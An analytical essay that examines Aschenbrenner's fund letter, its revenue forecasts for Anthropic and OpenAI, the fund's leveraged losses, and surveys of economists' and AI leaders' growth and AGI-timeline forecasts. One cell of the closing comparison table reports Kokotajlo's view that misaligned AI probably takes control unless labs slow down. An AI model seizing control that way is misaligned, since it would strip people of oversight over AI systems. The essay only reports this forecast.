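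Anthropic's $1.5 trillion offer price is harder to justify by this method. According to 克克, Aschenbrenner expects the company's annualized revenue to reach $600 billion to $780 billion by the end of 2027. 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026) reports that he puts its margin at 42% after the cost of training. At the midpoint of $690 billion in revenue, that margin gives a profit of $290 billion a year, which would take about five years to repay the offer price, before tax. At the third quarter's 15% adjusted operating margin, it would take over fourteen. To justify the price, Anthropic's profits must either keep growing quickly after 2027 or last well into the period when he expects most other companies' profits to disappear.

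He answers that frontier labs resemble makers of jet engines, while companies that build products on their models resemble airlines, which lose their profits to competition. Each new model can do work that earlier ones could not, so a lab can keep charging high prices even as its old models become cheap.

### From automated research to revenue

The revenue forecast starts with the pace of AI research. Computing power adjusted for software quality has grown about tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing about threefold. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Aschenbrenner infers from this that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. In the fund's model, 2027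 brings two to six years' worth of normal progress, with a median of three.

According to 凤凰网, Aschenbrenner admits that he assumed the curve behind the Claude dates rather than fitting it to data. He also says that AI lets researchers write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce and some of the work needs human judgment. That seems to support the low end of the two-to-six-year range better than the middle.

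The next step links progress to revenue. The labs' revenue has grown about fourfold a year, and the letter's figures roughly fit a rule in which each normal year of progress multiplies revenue by four. Investors, for example, expect Anthropic's annualized revenue to grow from $81 billion in October 2026 to between $120 billion and $200 billion at the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner says this implies only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's progress, and the rule gives 0.28 to 0.65. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion to Anthropic's $81 billion gives

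combined revenue at the end of 2027 = $131 billion × 4ⁿ

where n is the number of normal years of progress the labs make by then:

| Normal years of progress (n) | Combined annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (thirteen months with no acceleration) | $590 billion |
| 1.5 | $1.05 trillion |
| 2 | $2.1 trillion |
| 3 | $8.4 trillion |

Aschenbrenner's own simple model gives $6.3 trillion for three years of progress, so it must start from a lower figure or use slightly slower growth. A version that allows for delays in adoption gives about $2 trillion. In his main forecast, which is more cautious than either, he expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

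Under this rule, $1 trillion requires progress only about 1.35 times as fast as normal, which is less than the acceleration Aschenbrenner thinks has already happened. The forecast therefore depends more on revenue keeping up with capability than on superintelligence arriving in 2028.

In 2026, revenue grew more slowly than the rule implies. If AI progressed 1.5 to 2 times as fast as normal, revenue should have grown eight- to sixteenfold over a year. The two labs' combined revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to about $131 billion in the autumn, roughly a fivefold annual rate. Slow adoption could explain the gap, but the same delay would then affect revenue in 2027. At the fivefold rate, combined revenue would reach about $750 billion after another thirteen months.

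Even that requires OpenAI to start growing quickly again, or Anthropic to grow even faster. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion, Anthropic would need $950 billion to reach the combined $1 trillion, nearly twelve times its October figure.

### Who would pay a trillion dollars?

Aschenbrenner supports the forecast with two calculations about customers. One starts from the roughly $30 trillion a year that white-collar workers earn worldwide. A trillion dollars is only 3.3% of that. He estimates that coding already brings the labs about $90 billion a year, or 15% of what American employers pay software, IT and data workers. The 15% figure probably overstates how far AI has spread, because it divides revenue from programmers all over the world by American pay alone.

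The 3.3% also understates how much work AI would have to do. If AI costs a tenth as much as the people it replaces, then to earn $1 trillion of revenue it would have to replace $10 trillion of pay, a third of all white-collar work, in little more than a year. If it costs half as much, the share is about 7%. AI could replace fewer people if customers also bought work they would never have paid a person to do.

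The other calculation is 50,000 customers each spending $20 million a year. 凤凰网 describes these customers as companies, but 虎嗅网 and 克克 describe them as individual people, about 0.03% of the American workforce. Either would be hard for Anthropic to achieve. Only 1,900 customers now spend more than $1 million a year on its models, and one person using $20 million of AI a year would cost an employer as much as 133 workers paid $150,000 each.

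Aschenbrenner replies that some researchers at Anthropic already use Claude that heavily. But Anthropic can supply its own staff at cost, while a customer pays full price. Situational Awareness, an enthusiastic customer with almost 30 staff, was spending about $18 million a year on Claude in mid-November, or about $600,000 per person. The calculation shows that a trillion dollars could come from very few people, but it gives little reason to expect enough employers to pay so much.

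The supply of chips does not rule out the forecast. According to 克克, the letter gives a figure of 7.5 gigawatts for computing capacity in operation in 2026. If that refers to OpenAI and Anthropic, their $131 billion works out to about $2 per kilowatt-hour, which fits the letter's separate figures of $1.30 for OpenAI and $2.70 for Anthropic. If capacity doubled every nine months, it would reach about 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and $1 trillion would then require $5.60 per kilowatt-hour. Aschenbrenner expects $5 to $10 once AI does the work of a junior employee.

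Competition is a more serious threat. The investor Gavin Baker called the letter great, but warned that all the fund's main bets depend on the frontier labs staying few and able to set prices. Aschenbrenner puts Anthropic's gross margin on running models for customers at 85% to 86%, so customers pay about seven times what the computing costs. If rivals forced prices down to twice the computing cost, the usage that would have brought in $1 trillion would bring in $280 billion. Lower prices might attract enough new usage to bring revenue back to $1 trillion, but the labs would then need 3.6 times as many chips and would earn a gross margin of 50%.

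### The assets Aschenbrenner expects to lose value

Aschenbrenner expects about 400 of the companies in the S&P 500 to end up worth little. He starts from the $77 trillion market value of American non-financial companies. Physical assets account for about $28 trillion and the intellectual property on their balance sheets for $5 trillion. Investors pay the other $44 trillion for things that aren't on the balance sheets, such as employees' knowledge, brands and good management, which he thinks superintelligence could reproduce. For example, AI agents might make Microsoft Office unnecessary, and AI-designed drugs might compete with Eli Lilly's patented ones.

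Aschenbrenner's most striking example is Nvidia, which he writes "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years" (quoted in Landymore, *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*, 2026). Nvidia's advantages include its engineers' knowledge of chip design and CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Aschenbrenner cites Anthropic's Tom Brown, who said that Claude got AMD's rival chips working in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers several months.

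He nevertheless expects Nvidia to sell more chips over the next year or two than most analysts forecast. The two predictions are compatible. If the company in the earlier example, priced at 25 times earnings, made twice the expected profit for three years and then nothing, it would be worth 53 instead of 250, and an investor who bought it at 250 because they correctly predicted booming sales would still lose 79%.

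But a rival that used AI to copy Nvidia's designs would still have to compete for the same factories and memory to make the chips, and Nvidia can use AI to improve its own designs in the meantime. Aschenbrenner himself expects TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, to earn back its market value several times before robots build better factories. So his argument is a better reason to expect lower margins at Nvidia than to expect its collapse.

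Analysts cited by 凤凰网 raise a related objection that if AI makes engineers' knowledge easy to copy, it should also help rivals copy Anthropic and OpenAI. Aschenbrenner could reply that Nvidia's competitors can buy the same AI as Nvidia, while a leading lab can keep its best model to itself, but this would give the lab an advantage only for as long as it stays ahead.

Aschenbrenner also expects traditional safe assets to fail:

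- **Long-term bonds** lose value if real interest rates rise. If the 30-year real rate went from 2.75% to 10%, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose 87% of its value. This follows from the simple interest-rate rule, although unequal gains from AI or fear of losing work could keep rates low.
- **Gold** loses value if robots start mining asteroids in the early 2030s.
- **Property** loses value if robots can build cheaply anywhere. 财联社's *“AI神童”抛出五大惊人预测* (2026) adds that cities would lose their advantages as robots moved industry to remote areas.

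The argument about gold is weak. Mines produce roughly 3,600 tonnes a year, less than 2% of the gold people already own, so asteroid miners would have to bring back thousands of tonnes a year to change the total quickly. Metallic asteroids probably contain around one gram of gold per tonne, about as much as the ore in many mines on Earth. Matching present production would mean processing about 3.6 billion tonnes of asteroid. Robots capable of that could presumably also mine far more gold on Earth, and much sooner. Gold's price could fall even earlier if investors expected this. High real interest rates could also lower the price, because gold pays no interest.

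Cheap construction would lower the value of buildings more reliably than the value of land, because robots can build more apartments but cannot add land beside Central Park. People made rich by AI might also bid up the price of that land. Aschenbrenner makes the same kind of exception for the *Mona Lisa*, which he expects to keep its value because AI cannot make a unique historical object obsolete.

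### How the fund nearly failed

*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article that credits Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* with predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defense budget by 2027. The fund earned 439% in the first half of 2026 by buying shares of data-center suppliers, and its assets reached about $45 billion.

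Much of that was a bet with borrowed money. In July the fund's main stocks fell by around 30%, and Newcomer describes how, because of the debt, the fund was suddenly short of cash. The fund had also bet against the chipmaker Micron and several software companies, but these bets did not offset the losses. Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, but the deal fell through. Fortune (2026) reports that the investment firm Citadel then bought most of the fund's publicly traded shares at more than 10% below their market price. The fund kept its stake in Anthropic and was left with about $10 billion.

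According to 克克, the fund sold shares worth about $16 billion, and they rose by 15% to 29% about a day later, when the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged. The discount cost the fund at least $1.6 billion, and the fund missed a further gain of $2.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

A simplified example shows how much of such a loss comes from debt. Suppose shares fall by 30% and then rise by 20%:

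| Investor | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Has no debt and keeps the shares | 16% |
| Borrows as much as they invest and keeps the shares | 32% |
| Borrows the same amount, but has to sell before the rise at a 10% discount | 74% |

All three investors own the same shares and have the same opinion of them, but the third loses more than four times as much as the first because the lender decides when to sell.

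Some of the fund's investors did badly even though the fund was up for the year. An investment of $100 in January was worth $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 left three months later and would need a gain of 186% to recover. Varun puts the total loss in July at about $35 billion, one of the largest trading losses in history.

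The fund has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling (betting that shares will fall). It is also hiring a chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner describes the new policy as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." But he may borrow again at lower levels. At the end of September, the fund also held options to buy $389 million of shares in Bloom Energy, which makes power systems for data centers, and $333 million in the cloud company Nebius. An option can't lead to a forced sale, but it expires worthless if the share price doesn't rise in time, so the fund can still lose money even if its prediction later proves right.

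### Reactions

Many critics accept part of the forecast but object to how Aschenbrenner acted on it. Damodaran wrote in August that the fund's problem was that conviction had made its positions too large, not that it had bet on AI. Elon Musk joked that the fund should rename itself to admit it lacked situational awareness. A few hours later he said that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots, but that timing was extremely important on such a volatile exponential curve.

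Landymore is more critical, calling the fund's earlier bets zealous, if not delusional. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) has a more mixed headline and presents the letter as a summary of how differently Silicon Valley and Wall Street see AI.

Fact-checkers also found mistakes in the letter, but its claim that Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash may be correct. 凤凰网 cites the website FourWeekMBA, which objected to that figure because filings showed $131.9 billion at the end of September. But Anthropic's share offering closed four days before the date of the letter. If most of the $93.5 billion it raised went to the company, $200 billion is about right.

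The other correction matters more. The letter describes Nvidia as guaranteeing at least $4.9 billion of revenue to Sharon AI, a company that rents out computing power. Sharon AI's filing gives $4.88 billion as the maximum, which depends on delivery and on how reliably the equipment runs. Sharon AI was the fund's largest disclosed public shareholding in September, worth $441 million, and an investor who relies on a few years of profit needs to know whether a revenue figure is a minimum or a maximum.

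Aschenbrenner writes that in a year either the fund or the market will look very embarrassed, but both could be wrong. If the labs' combined revenue reaches $750 billion, as 2026's growth rate would suggest, his forecast of $1 trillion will have been too high, but investors who expected at most $200 billion from Anthropic will probably have been further off.

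## What forecasters and economists expect

Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 and that it will transform the economy soon afterwards. Many people accept only one of these predictions. Some economists think AI's abilities are already growing explosively, yet expect the economy to grow by only 4–5% a year. Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Explosive growth from AI automation*, does not expect AI to automate all work until about 2040. Investors need to forecast both when AGI will arrive and how it will affect the economy, because the arrival date alone is not enough to predict output, wages or profits.

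### A survey of economists and AI experts

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The survey took about eight hours to complete and ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, and just two of the economists came from a list of famous names such as Nobel prize winners, so the sample may not be typical of the profession.

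The survey avoided the term AGI and described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030:

- **Slow.** AI assists people and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk, and robots can help in any home or factory.

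An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people, whether or not companies have adopted it. The rapid scenario goes further than AGI because it includes physical work as well as cognitive work. Participants estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for AI in 2030. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid scenario 14%.

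Participants then forecast average yearly GDP growth over two five-year periods, first using everything they believed about AI and then assuming each scenario. These are the medians:

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if rapid | One-in-ten chance of more than this, 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
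| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth, even in the rapid scenario. But the economists' main forecast of 2.5% growth is more optimistic than two official projections for the late 2040s, which are 1.3% and 1.6%.

The economists' growth forecasts depend little on when powerful AI arrives. For 2025–29, their median forecasts are 2.0% growth in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by each scenario's average probability gives 2.5%. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would increase the weighted average to only 2.8%.

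In their written answers, the economists mostly cited slow and uneven adoption, an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when companies would have had at least fifteen years to adopt AI that surpasses people at most tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, growth approaches 10% by 2040, above the typical economist's one-in-ten figure. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

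The economists expect larger changes in work and ownership. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who have or want a job falls from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, gives the economists' 80% range for that share as 45.5% to 61%. Unemployment reaches only 6%, partly because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Output more than doubles between 2025 and 2050, but median household income rises only 24% from its 2023 level after inflation, to $100,000. The richest tenth of households own 80% of wealth, up from 71%.

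These forecasts imply a moderate gain for owners of capital. Workers receive 45% of output in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 50% in the economists' main forecast. Output is also 25% larger, so owners' income is about 38% larger. Published valuations of Anthropic differ by a factor of ten, so an investor who accepts these forecasts should care much more about which companies earn the profits than about how fast the economy grows.

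### Later surveys and a wager

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies. In June and July 2026, the median expert on the panel predicted that advanced economies would be growing 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median of close to 6% for developing economies, which grew 4.4% in 2025. Some panelists feared that AI would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and cut off the usual route out of poverty. The 5% forecast for advanced economies is close to the AI experts' 5.3% in the earlier survey, although the questions covered different countries.

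The panel also estimated how much American chatbot users would, on average, need to be paid to go without AI for a month. The median estimate was about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 by 2030 if progress is rapid. A subscriber who pays $20 a month gives the chatbot's maker about 4% of the 2026 value, and many users pay nothing. The average depends heavily on a minority of enthusiastic users, and people can demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

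Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports a late-November poll of macroeconomists. They expected growth to continue, and their most common forecast was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later. They thought its most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. The largest cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026, equal to roughly 1.6% of American output, although much of that will be spent on imported equipment. A collapse in AI investment could therefore cause a recession well before AI produces an economic boom.

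Few people have bet money on very fast growth. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession would not be enough. The writer Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20% chance. That is far higher than the economists' forecasts suggest, but it comes from a bet between two people rather than a market. The odds may also be distorted because whoever bet on fast growth would, if they won, be paid when an extra dollar might matter less.

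### When AI might match the best experts

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenarios *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. In the November 27 podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave it a 10–20% chance.

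They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving itself for long with the same chips and data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to be very confident that it can. His median date for full automation is 2040, which is earlier than suggested by the title of a 2025 podcast with him and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. There, the two compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower.

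The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, said in November 2026 that he had shortened his forecast over the previous three months. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. He argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because labs want methods that work and don't much care whether anyone understands why.

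*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeats Patel's view that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. He does not think they could already do all office work if companies adopted them. His forecast depends on automated research giving models the missing abilities.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that forecasters moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, as Kokotajlo and two colleagues did, and earlier again in 2026.

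Dates from forecasting platforms depend heavily on the definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes Metaculus's definition as too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other AI, and too loose because an AI could satisfy it without being able to do most remote jobs. Metaculus's forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048.

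### Economists who expect modest gains

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity in 2024. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so would reduce the cost of those tasks by an average of about 14%. He multiplied these figures to get a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

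Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, updated in November 2026 by Acemoglu's own research center, attributes the gap between the estimates to their different inputs. The formula can produce large gains. If AI changed half of all tasks and halved their cost, productivity would rise by 25% in ten years, or about 2.3% a year. Acemoglu's estimate covers the gradual adoption of AI like that of 2024, not the effects of AGI.

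Ben Moll and Alex Imas are more optimistic about the technology. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call themselves extremely bullish and think the explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4–5%, about twice the recent rate. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

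### What lab leaders predict

The people who run AI companies tend to predict much faster growth. Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said AI could raise growth to about 10–15% a year. They also quote Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, a prediction Elon Musk endorsed. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year. But an economy growing 15% a year doubles about every five years, so Douglas may not be predicting faster growth than Amodei.

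Nearer-term predictions are less dramatic. The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) reports that Musk thinks AI could double American growth to 4% in 2027, while the Federal Reserve's median projection is 2.4%. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark argued GDP could reach that level under "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish. American GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, so reaching $44 trillion by 2030 would take growth of about 8% a year, or less in real terms if Clark's figure includes inflation.

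Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI also expect demand for human labor to disappear eventually. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that people with this view often propose a universal basic income or higher taxes on capital. Amodei suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, whereas the economists' median forecast for 2030 is 6%, even if AI progress is rapid.

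All these companies need investors' money, and predictions of extraordinary growth make their share prices easier to justify. Predictions of mass unemployment are less obviously self-serving, because they invite taxes and regulation, but they also advertise how capable the product is. Lab leaders do see new models before anyone else, which helps them judge what AI will be able to do, but not how quickly hospitals or builders will use it.

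Anthropic's own economists treat growth rates like those Amodei describes as an extreme case. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fit the middle path, with GDP rising by 8% and cognitive employment falling by 4% by 2030.

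### The forecasts side by side

Blank cells mean that the source gives no forecast on that point in the works discussed here.

| Source | Date for advanced AI | Growth | Wages and jobs | Who owns the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | 61% chance of the moderate or rapid scenario by 2030 (14% for rapid alone) | 2.5% a year; 3.5% in 2045–49 if rapid | If rapid, 55% of adults have or want a job in 2050 | If rapid, richest tenth own 80% of wealth; workers get 45% of output |
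| AI experts in Karger and colleagues | 62% chance of the moderate or rapid scenario by 2030 | 3.0% in 2045–49; 5.3% if rapid | If rapid, 54% of adults have or want a job in 2050 | If rapid, richest tenth own 80% of wealth; workers get 40% of output |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme path | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | 15% a year by 2030 | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed | Workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45% |
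| Moll and Imas | | 4–5% for 10–15 years | | |
| Acemoglu (2024) | | 0.07 points a year of extra productivity | | Workers' share falls |
| Kokotajlo | Automated AI research in 2027, slightly more likely than not | | | Misaligned AI probably takes control unless labs slow down |
| Patel | Best experts matched by 2030 | | | Owners of capital, unless governments tax it heavily |
| Erdil | Full automation, median 2040 | Even odds of explosive growth this century if AGI arrives | | |
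| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence in 2028 | Possibly 30% a year or more | | |
| Amodei | | 10–15% a year | Unemployment of 10–20% within five years (said in 2025) | |
| Musk | | 4% in 2027 | | |

The people who predict the earliest dates for advanced AI often don't give a growth rate, and most of the economists don't give a date. Combining Patel's date with Amodei's growth rate would produce a forecast that neither has made.

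### Where the disagreements come from

Writers disagree about how much of the gap comes from timelines. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes it largely to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists do not. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and reached the opposite conclusion. About 16% came from disagreement over what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement over which level AI would reach. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

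Timelines account for so little of the disagreement partly because these economists expect even rapid AI to add only about one percentage point to growth. Suppose one forecaster gives advanced AI a 10% chance and another gives it 90%. If both think it would raise growth from 2.3% to 3.3%, their probability-weighted forecasts are 2.4% and 3.2%. If both think it would raise growth from 2% to 30%, their forecasts are 4.8% and 27.2%. Timelines therefore matter much more to people who think AGI would cause explosive growth than to the economists in the survey. Some economists may also have imagined weaker AI than others in the same scenario, in which case some of their apparent disagreement about AI's economic effects would be disagreement about its capabilities.

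Moll, Imas and Amodei all expect AI to become extremely capable, but Moll and Imas disagree with Amodei about bottlenecks. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether chips and data will be a bottleneck for AI research, so they forecast different dates.

Definitions make some disagreements look larger than they are. Erdil's date of 2040 for full automation and Patel's date of 2030 for AI that matches the best experts in every field could both be right, because full automation also requires machines for physical work, and robots may still be in short supply when AI reaches Patel's milestone. Clark calls growth of 8% "singularity-like", but in the mathematical sense a singularity would mean output growing to infinity in a finite time.

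Political disagreement is mostly about who should receive the gains. The public's growth forecasts are close to the economists', but 57% of the public supports a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Economists prefer retraining, which 72% support. Many participants thought rapid AI progress would make redistribution more likely, and some considered a basic income inevitable in that case.

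### What past accuracy is worth

Forecasts of AI's abilities have recently been too cautious, as Todd found by scoring them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026, in 88 hours. One success doesn't prove that 60% was too low, but it came fourteen years before the deadline. This is a good reason to take early dates for advanced AI seriously.

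AI's faster-than-expected progress is a much weaker reason to expect fast economic growth. AI's abilities exceeded most expectations in 2026, but the Federal Reserve still projects growth of 2.4% for 2027. So far, that fits Moll and Imas's view that capabilities can grow very rapidly without economic growth quickly following. It also fits the earlier example, in which gradual automation raises growth sharply only near the end.

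Correctly predicting AI companies' revenue doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue is about $131 billion, only 0.4% of American GDP. It could grow tenfold mostly by replacing other spending, with little effect on total output.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to judge. Nobody can score a forecast of growth under rapid AI progress unless that progress happens, and the forecasts for 2050 will take decades to check in any case. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to conditional ones.

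The forecasts for 2030 will be easier to check, but the results may not show which of the more moderate views was right. Average growth of 3% would fall between the economists' main forecast and their forecast for rapid AI progress, and either forecast could easily be off by half a point for reasons unrelated to AI. Growth of 15% would be unmistakable, so anyone who values Anthropic on the assumption that it will happen by 2030 will know within about four years whether they were right.
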